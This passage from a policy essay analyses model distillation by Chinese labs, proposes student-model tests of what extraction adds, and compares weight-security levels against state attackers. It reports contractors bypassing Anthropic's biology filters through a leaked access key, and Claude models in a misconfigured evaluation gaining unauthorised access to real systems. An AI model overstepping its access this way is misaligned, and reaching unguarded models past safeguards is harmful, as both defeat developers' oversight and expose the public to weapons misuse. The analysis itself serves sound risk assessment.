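The advantage would recur if developers kept releasing better models. With one new generation a year and the same two delays each time, the state would be a generation ahead of where it would otherwise have been for seven months of every twelve. This assumes that the state would stay 12 months behind without extraction. If it would instead have fallen further behind each year, the advantage from the releases would be even larger.

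The extraction argument is weaker when the state already has an equally capable system. Withholding the next model won't undo what the state learned from earlier ones, so releasing it might add nothing to the state's capabilities, even if the state built its system through extraction. But that system still can't be the baseline for judging the releases that helped build it, or the practice of releasing such models, because the same reasoning would have excused each of those earlier releases in turn.

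The effect of a release also depends on whether the state could distil another company's model instead. Suppose a rival releases an equally good model one month later. If the first developer held its model back, the state would distil the rival's and reach the ability in month 6 instead of month 5. The first release therefore speeds the state up by only one month, rather than seven. Neither company would change much by holding back alone, although the two releases together give the state seven months.

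### How much did extraction contribute?

The seven months in the example are the difference between a 12-month lag without distillation and a 5-month lag with it, and nobody knows the real difference. Published estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones describe companies that could already distil, so they correspond only to the 5-month figure.

American officials and Anthropic think distillation contributes a lot to Chinese AI progress. CyberScoop reports that the agencies behind the September advisory consider distillation a critical part of China's AI industrial policy. Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese companies' advances "depend in significant part" on abilities taken from American models.

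Several people outside the companies and the government disagree. Toner thinks distillation clearly helps but is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up, and stresses that their researchers are innovative. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly describes outputs from frontier models as an excellent way to start teaching a model to reason, but far from the main cause of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback for some companies, and would hurt independent ones more than large technology groups with plenty of their own data.

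The value of distillation also changes over time. In February, Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argued that Claude was a much better teacher of agentic work (long tasks that a model does by itself) than earlier versions, but that this advantage would shrink within months as other models caught up. By the summer, strong open-weight models were also serving as teachers. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert expects this to continue, partly because open models may be easier to learn from. A state that lost access to Claude could then distil a model it had legally downloaded.

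Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, however, argues that laboratories with less computing power are unlikely to find new techniques faster than those with more, so they must replicate the leaders' discoveries. Without any copying, a long delay is therefore plausible. But companies also replicate discoveries by reading papers and hiring people, so preventing distillation would cause only part of that delay.

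None of these writers estimates the contribution in months. The sceptics' reasons seem better supported than the claim that distillation is central, since DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February account are very few for training a frontier model. The much larger campaigns later in the year make it harder to assume that the contribution is small, although companies may collect far more data than they use. It would be useful to know how quickly Chinese companies match models that were never on general sale. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview, for example, so a Chinese company that matched it quickly would probably have needed little help from its outputs. But such a company could have learned from Anthropic's later public models instead.

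Even without a good estimate, the dispute means that a developer relying on the comparable-system argument needs some reason beyond the existence of a strong Chinese model to think the state would have had the ability without the release.

### From companies to governments

All the organisations that Anthropic accused are companies, and the advisory's phrase about government awareness is a much weaker claim than that Beijing ordered the campaigns. A company might distil Claude to sell a better programming assistant and have no interest in weapons.

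Governments can still use what companies build. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites research that found dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems based on DeepSeek's models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* finds that much of the Chinese research on making distillation harder to detect comes from researchers affiliated with the military, the defence industry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It also finds that Chinese organisations use distilled models, or propose to use them, in surveillance, military and cyber operations.

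This is good evidence that the military has access to models that companies may have improved by distillation. It is weaker evidence that extraction gave the military an ability it needed, because a distilled model that sorts documents for an army office may do nothing that an older model couldn't.

The relayed requests are more direct evidence of dependence. The customer with the surveillance footage received Claude's answers under Kimi's name, so the apparently domestic system was partly American. If Anthropic had withheld Claude, that customer would have had only Kimi. If Anthropic had treated Kimi's apparent performance as proof of what the Chinese military could do alone, it would have counted Claude's answers as part of that ability.

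### Coding skills and dangerous skills

The distillation campaigns are also limited as evidence because most requests sought reasoning, programming and tool use. For cyberattacks, these are close to the dangerous ability, since an agent that can find and fix faults in a large program has much of the skill needed to find and exploit them.

Zhipu's campaign targeted hacking capabilities directly. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers turned public records of software flaws into hacking exercises, used another American company's best model to solve them, and had Claude Opus 4.6 grade the answers. They had first tried Anthropic's Fable, but gave up on it when its cyber safeguards made the results poor.

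In April, a White House memo warned of Chinese campaigns to steal AI secrets, as Axios reports in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Lebovic's *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026) quotes the memo's claim that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on some benchmarks. Lebovic thinks this is no longer consistently true and gives the cybersecurity abilities of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. If the memo is right, a developer should be wary of calling a distilled model comparable because of its benchmark scores, but extraction can give a state a system that really is comparable, at least for hacking, if Lebovic is right.

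None of the campaigns in the table targeted biological or chemical weapons. But Anthropic reports from its own research that a student model can gain dangerous biological abilities even when the exchanges it is trained on contain little about biology, because better reasoning helps with most subjects. For chemistry, *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that open-source student models could close about 40% of the gap between themselves and an unrestricted frontier model on hazardous tasks. They closed more of it with stronger teacher models and more training data.

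A 40% recovery is substantial, but it doesn't produce a comparable system. If the student first scored 30 on a test and the unrestricted teacher scored 80, the student would end up at 50. A national laboratory with better models and more data might get closer, but it might also gain less, because a model that is already strong has less to learn.

The case for testing with states in mind is therefore strongest for cyberattacks, because distillers have sought the relevant skills and a lead of a few months can be very valuable. For biological weapons, extraction matters more because other actors might get the distilled model than because states might.

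### How extracted abilities reach novices

Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights. If one of them distils a dangerous ability from another developer's model into a model it publishes, anyone can download the result, including people the original developer's filters would have stopped. Anthropic stresses that models distilled from Claude don't inherit its safeguards. The company that trains such a model can add its own safeguards, but people who download the weights can remove them.

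As in METR's start-up example, one organisation would do the difficult work and someone else would misuse the result. A developer's threat model for novices may therefore need to include Chinese companies, even if the developer is right to leave out the Chinese state as an attacker.

Extraction can add many expected deaths even if the student model is much weaker than its teacher. In the earlier invented example, a model's help to people with basic technical training added 2,000 expected deaths a year from biological attacks. Suppose the developer's safeguards block all of that help, but an open-weight student provides 40% of it. The student then adds 800 expected deaths a year. If extraction makes that student available seven months earlier, the original release is responsible for about 470 expected deaths.

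The weakest assumption is that 40% of the ability gives a novice 40% of the benefit. A student model that got most steps right but one wrong might be useless to a novice who missed the error, as novices did in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. It could be much more useful to a trained biologist whose work the original model's filters would block.

Open-weight developers also improve their models without distillation, and novices will eventually get many of the same abilities that way. As with states, the release is responsible only for how much sooner this happens. For a rare and catastrophic harm, a delay of months could be valuable if governments used it to improve the screening of DNA orders or to stockpile vaccines.

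### What developers should test

Most misuse evaluations examine the model that the developer is about to release. To learn what extraction would add, the developer could also test a student. It would take a strong open-weight model, train it on answers obtained through the interface that customers will have, with safeguards switched on, and run the same misuse evaluation before and after. The share of the gap that the student recovers is

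g = (s₁ − s₀) / (t − s₀)

where s₀ and s₁ are the student's scores before and after training and t is the score of the new model without safeguards. In the example with scores of 30, 50 and 80, g is 40%.

The test needs a control, because a distiller could use a different teacher. The developer should train a second copy of the student on outputs from the best model already available, using the same prompts and the same amount of data. If that copy scored 42, the new model would account for only 8 of the 20 points gained, and the other 12 would be available without it. This comparison would be especially useful for judging marginal risk because it addresses Lambert's point about open-weight teachers.

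An experiment much smaller than a campaign of 151 million exchanges may still be informative, because Anthropic found that distillation could greatly improve coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. A developer could train student models on 10,000, 100,000 and a million exchanges and see whether the score is still rising at a million, as testers can do with token budgets. It would have to repeat the experiment for important new models, because students learn more from a stronger teacher. It should also guard the student as carefully as the original model, since a successful experiment produces a dangerous model with few safeguards.

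Such a test would suit developers worried about either states or novices. For a state, the developer could start from the best model the state is thought to have and measure how much closer the release brings that model to the frontier. For novices, it could give the finished student model to people with basic training and measure their uplift directly.

The experiment can't show how many exchanges a real company would collect before the developer stopped it. That depends on how well the developer checks identities, limits access and detects coordinated accounts, and developers can keep improving these safeguards after release. Zhipu's move away from Fable suggests that safeguards on a particular ability can make that ability less attractive to distil. But its researchers switched to models they thought had weaker protection, so one company's precautions may just push distillers towards a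 competitor. Restricting access also seems to help. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 by September, though it may have missed some.

Developers shouldn't count on hiding part of a model's reasoning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that defences that look effective in simple tests can fail against a more capable laboratory.

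Toner warns that stricter controls against distillation will probably flag legitimate customers too, and prefers steps that also help against other misuse, such as sharing intelligence about attackers. A developer could use a student test to decide where the inconvenience is worthwhile. If the new model taught a student little that existing models couldn't, distillation would be no reason to put biologists or programmers through extra checks. If it taught a great deal about hacking, the developer could keep the strongest hacking abilities for vetted customers and leave ordinary programming open.

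Governments can punish distillers, while developers can only close their accounts. Just Security proposes that the United States start with export restrictions on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and move to full financial sanctions if the companies don't stop distilling. Sanctions might deter a company that sells abroad, but they would do little to deter a military laboratory that already expects them. They also can't recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded.

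## Which attackers must the model's weights be protected from?

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the original model, whereas a company that distils a rival's model has to train an imitation. Google DeepMind (2025) warned that access to the weights allows people to remove most safeguards. A thief can also run the model on private machines, where the developer can't read the requests, close the account or limit how much computing the thief uses.

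Developers therefore choose threat actors a second time when they decide how well to guard the weights. For a misuse evaluation they ask who could do harm with the model, and for security they ask who could copy it, so the two lists can differ greatly. A small terrorist cell might gain more from a model than anyone else but have no chance of breaking into the developer's systems. An intelligence agency might be very good at breaking in, but the developer might have left it out of the misuse tests because its government already has a strong model.

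Spies can steal a model as soon as it exists, even if the developer has held it back because it seemed too dangerous to sell. If the model is poorly guarded, withholding it may stop only customers from getting it.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual standard is the set of five security levels (SL1 to SL5) in RAND's study of weight theft. Each level corresponds to one of the five tiers of attacker described earlier.

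| Level | Whom the protections should stop | Who might still get through |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A professional hacker making a moderate effort |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | A crime syndicate, or an employee with access |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A leading state's standard operation |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | A leading state's top-priority operation |
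| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | Possibly the same institutions |

Even the top security level does not guarantee protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to set detailed requirements for that level, describes it as security that "could plausibly thwart" such operations.

Each security level is defined by the operations it should withstand, so "secure against states" is ambiguous. A company at SL4 might withstand a leading state's routine operations but lose its weights if the same state made stealing them a top priority, which becomes more likely as the model becomes more capable.

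Spies may also want research techniques. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the levels to cover these techniques and identify 44 ways of stealing them. Some techniques are simple enough for an employee to give away in a brief conversation or by leaving a screen in view. Anyone with enough hardware can use stolen weights, but a new training technique mostly helps people who can already train a frontier model. Top-tier states would therefore benefit most, and techniques stolen earlier may partly explain why their systems are comparable, as may distilled outputs.

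### Anthropic's exclusions and its higher target

Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard covers models that could help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's plans for the standard included granting employees only temporary access to the weights, with a colleague's approval, and planting fake weights to expose intruders. At first, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated employees working for a state. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state has compromised.

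Anthropic explains why in its policy's changelog. The biological threat it had in mind requires many people to have an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak (one that works on nearly any request) was more likely to cause that than theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. The standard also covered a threshold for automated AI research, but there Anthropic feared sabotage by an AI system inside the company, which generally doesn't depend on theft.

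The comparison with jailbreaks considers how likely each event is but not how long its effects last. A developer can fix a jailbreak but can't recall stolen weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a universal jailbreak has a 50% chance of appearing each year and works for one month. The public can then expect 0.5 months of unguarded access a year. If a public leak of the weights has a 5% chance each year, and the leaked model stays dangerous for twelve months until freely available models catch up, the leak adds an expected 0.6 months, slightly more than the jailbreak despite being a tenth as likely.

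The small number of employees capable of stealing the weights is not very reassuring either, since one is enough. The exclusion is also considerably wider than it sounds if "insider" includes staff at the data centres and cloud companies that host the weights.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy recommends that the whole industry adopt much stronger security, "roughly in line with RAND SL4", once a model could help a well-resourced team create a new chemical or biological weapon. The exact level would depend on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible governance regime that enforces Anthropic's recommendations. In the part on automated research, the policy adds that actors inside such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights.

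The comparable-system argument would leave a state out of the misuse tests if it had a good model, but Anthropic's criterion would leave a state off the security list only if it accepted enforceable safety rules. A state with an excellent model and no such rules could therefore be left out of the misuse tests and still be at the top of the security list.

The policy's recommendation on automated research covers theft of the weights as well as use of the product, and it extends to users backed by top-tier states. Anthropic again suggests roughly SL4, which looks too low. SL4 should stop a leading state's standard operations, but a model that could replace whole research teams would probably justify a top-priority operation. The recommendation on insiders is stricter, since it covers employees with the most access, including the chief executive.

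None of this binds Anthropic unconditionally. Its plans include research into unusual ways to secure models against the world's best-resourced attackers, but no promise to reach SL4.

### Are the people who need the model able to steal it?

In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind reasoned that the people who gain most from a model's help with weapons of mass destruction would probably be unable to steal it. If that is right, a company can spend less on stopping elite hackers, because they would have little use for a stolen model.

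The reasoning works well for lone novices. It is weaker when a model helps experts most, because they are more likely to have money or a government behind them. It also assumes that an actor who is weak in biology is weak at hacking. North Korea is an obvious problem for that assumption. It has a suspected biological weapons programme but no frontier AI company, and the FBI blamed its hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025. Such a state could need the model's help and be able to steal its weights.

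A capable thief could also pass the weights on. A state might share them with an ally or lose them to a spy, and a criminal group might sell them. In the earlier invented figures for biological attacks, an unprotected model adds 2,000 expected deaths a year through novices and 2,500 through a top-tier state whose own model is somewhat worse. Suppose the state has a 10% chance of stealing the weights in a given year, and stolen weights have a 20% chance of reaching the public.

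| Who uses the stolen model | Calculation | Added expected deaths in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Novices, after a leak | 2,000 × 10% × 20% | 40 |
| The state that stole it | 2,500 × 10% | 250 |

On these numbers, Google DeepMind is right that theft helps novices little, even allowing for leaks. The larger risk comes from the state, which DeepMind's threshold for biological harm doesn't mention. If the state's own model were as good as the stolen one, the 250 would fall to zero and only the leak would remain. The case for modest security and the case for leaving states out of the tests therefore both depend on how the two models compare, which is uncertain.

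Weak attackers are also getting better at theft. Nevo, who led RAND's study, expects in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models themselves will empower adversaries with fewer resources. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI using Claude. Breaking into a company falls far short of copying its best model, and security researchers are not novices. But three people are far closer to RAND's lower tiers than to a state operation, and a developer can't assume that attackers will be no more skilled after the next model release than they are today.

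Google has since raised its standard. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in the April 2026 version Google asks for "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks, which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state actors to RAND's SL2. This closes part of the gap, because the standard now covers groups such as a crime syndicate that might sell the weights. SL2+ still doesn't seem intended to stop a state that steals a model for its own use.

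Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also lets the company accept less than the recommended level of security. Google can judge its security adequate if, for example, it matches or exceeds what others apply to models with similar capabilities or risks. The reasoning is sensible, since a spy who finds one company's model well guarded can steal an equally good one elsewhere, and Google notes that some protections lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. But if every developer used its competitors as the standard, all of them could pass with security that a capable state could defeat. It would be better for developers to respond to a rival's weak security by pressing for common rules, and to keep reporting which attackers could defeat their own.

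### What the December 2026 reviews found

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI. The reviews placed both companies at or below level three (SL-3) on RAND's scale, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), so their protections might stop criminals but could fail against skilled hackers working for a government. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

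Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said that RAND had conducted them without access to Anthropic's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic immediately responded to Reuters, which could not verify the report.

The ratings came from two unnamed people, and outsiders could easily miss protections or weaknesses they weren't allowed to see. The broad conclusion is still credible, because Anthropic had published something similar in August. Faisal writes that Anthropic's risk report described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current security. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could yet meet that standard and that it was investing heavily to get there.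 An independent analysis, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, also put frontier companies at about SL3.

SL3 is at least one level below what Anthropic recommends for the most dangerous models, and the next level is the one that deals with states. The gap is hard to close quickly. Rosen thinks companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict what employees can see, all of which could slow their research. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more and that the government should require it. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they have at least begun to hire from American intelligence agencies.

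The cryptography findings from the same week make the reviews more worrying, because a state that stole one of the unreleased models might be able to find the same weaknesses. Keeping the weaknesses secret therefore also requires protecting the model that found them from theft.

### Reaching an unguarded model without stealing it

People can avoid the safeguards on a public product without stealing the model's weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case that came to light in April 2026. A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could also use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's strongest models, without the filters that block dangerous biology.

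The contractors did not have the weights, and no one has reported that a state backed them. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, which it could not have done if the weights had been stolen. But two weeks would be long enough for a trained biologist to get past a step that had held up a project. Anthropic had failed to consider these platforms in its earlier report, and it later raised its risk estimate for its February models from very low to low.

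Outside evaluators such as SecureBio pose a similar problem because they also work with versions that lack some safeguards. An attacker who could not break into OpenAI or Anthropic might try a small evaluation group instead. If the evaluator uses the model through the developer's servers, the intruder gets temporary access that the developer can cut off. If the evaluator holds a copy of the weights, its security matters as much as the developer's.

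Mistakes in a test environment can cause harm even without an intruder. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, being evaluated without cyber safeguards, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models reached the internet because someone had misconfigured a third-party evaluation environment.

Tests for state-level attackers would make all this harder, because more specialists would need to use a model without its safeguards for longer, and perhaps to retrain it. This is a good reason to limit where evaluators can work and what they can take away, but not to skip the tests, because a capable state may obtain the model whether or not anyone has studied what it could do with it.

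### Checking one list of actors against the other

A developer can easily assign misuse evaluations to one team and the security of the weights to another, each with its own list of attackers. Either list may look reasonable alone, but problems appear when the two are considered together.

| | Security should stop this actor | Security probably can't stop this actor |
|---|---|---|
| **Misuse tests include the actor** | Test the product with its safeguards, and the model without them in case security fails | Assume the actor has the weights and can retrain the model |
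| **Misuse tests leave the actor out** | The decision relies on the security working | Nobody has measured what a likely thief would gain |

Both teams can easily leave out a top-tier state, one because the state can build a comparable system itself and the other because no company can yet stop it from stealing the weights. Both reasons may be true, but if the state can steal the weights, it is more important to be right that it could build a comparable system without them.

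A state's attempts to steal a model are also evidence that its own models are less capable. If Chinese laboratories' models could already do everything that Claude can, their government would have less reason to spend money and risk a diplomatic row to copy it. The evidence is fairly weak, since spies may want the model for commercial reasons, or to look for flaws in a product that American agencies use. Still, it is hard for a developer to justify telling its evaluators that a state doesn't need the model while telling its security team that the same state badly wants it.

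If the state really has a system as capable as the model, stealing the weights would add little to what its own weapons scientists can do. The developer should focus on whether the state might pass the weights to someone who lacks such a system. If the state's system is worse, the developer needs to know what the state could do with the stolen model that it can't do with its own. To find out, the developer could give experienced specialists the model without safeguards, let them retrain it, and compare their work with what they can do using the best model the state is thought to have.

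This would be a harder test than most developers run on closed models. Meta, for instance, considers further training by an attacker only if it plans to publish the weights. That is appropriate for attackers whom its security can stop. But attackers who can steal the weights can train a closed model much as they could an open one, and OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss is a better example of how to test for these attackers.

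A stolen model has at least one disadvantage compared with a subscription, which is that the thief has to supply the chips to run it. Developers therefore need to make different assumptions about the computing power available to thieves and to customers. A state short of chips might do more harm as a disguised customer than as a thief.

A developer that includes well-resourced criminal groups in its misuse tests, because a model would help them a great deal, should also check that its security can stop those groups from stealing the weights. If the security team has planned only for opportunistic hackers, strong filters on the product may make the weights a more attractive target.

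Both lists need updating when a model turns out to have an unexpected ability. For example, if a model proves able to break encryption, a state that previously had no reason to steal it may make it a top-priority target, and the model's existing security may no longer be adequate.

### When the weights are public

Security still matters before an open-weight model is published, because someone could tamper with it, but afterwards anyone can get the weights without stealing them. The developer therefore can't exclude any actor from its misuse tests on the ground that they would never get an unguarded copy. Google's framework reflects this by allowing the company to publish weights without the usual protection against theft only if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

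Hardware remains an obstacle because, as the US telecommunications agency NTIA points out, large models are more likely to need commercial data centres. This may slow a novice with an old laptop, but it will not stop anyone who can rent a few machines.

Open-weight models also affect the risk that closed models will be stolen. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, had weak safeguards and hacking abilities in the same class as its own Mythos models (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). If Anthropic is right, hackers have less reason to steal a closed model with similar abilities, but they can also use GLM-5.3 to help them steal a more capable one.
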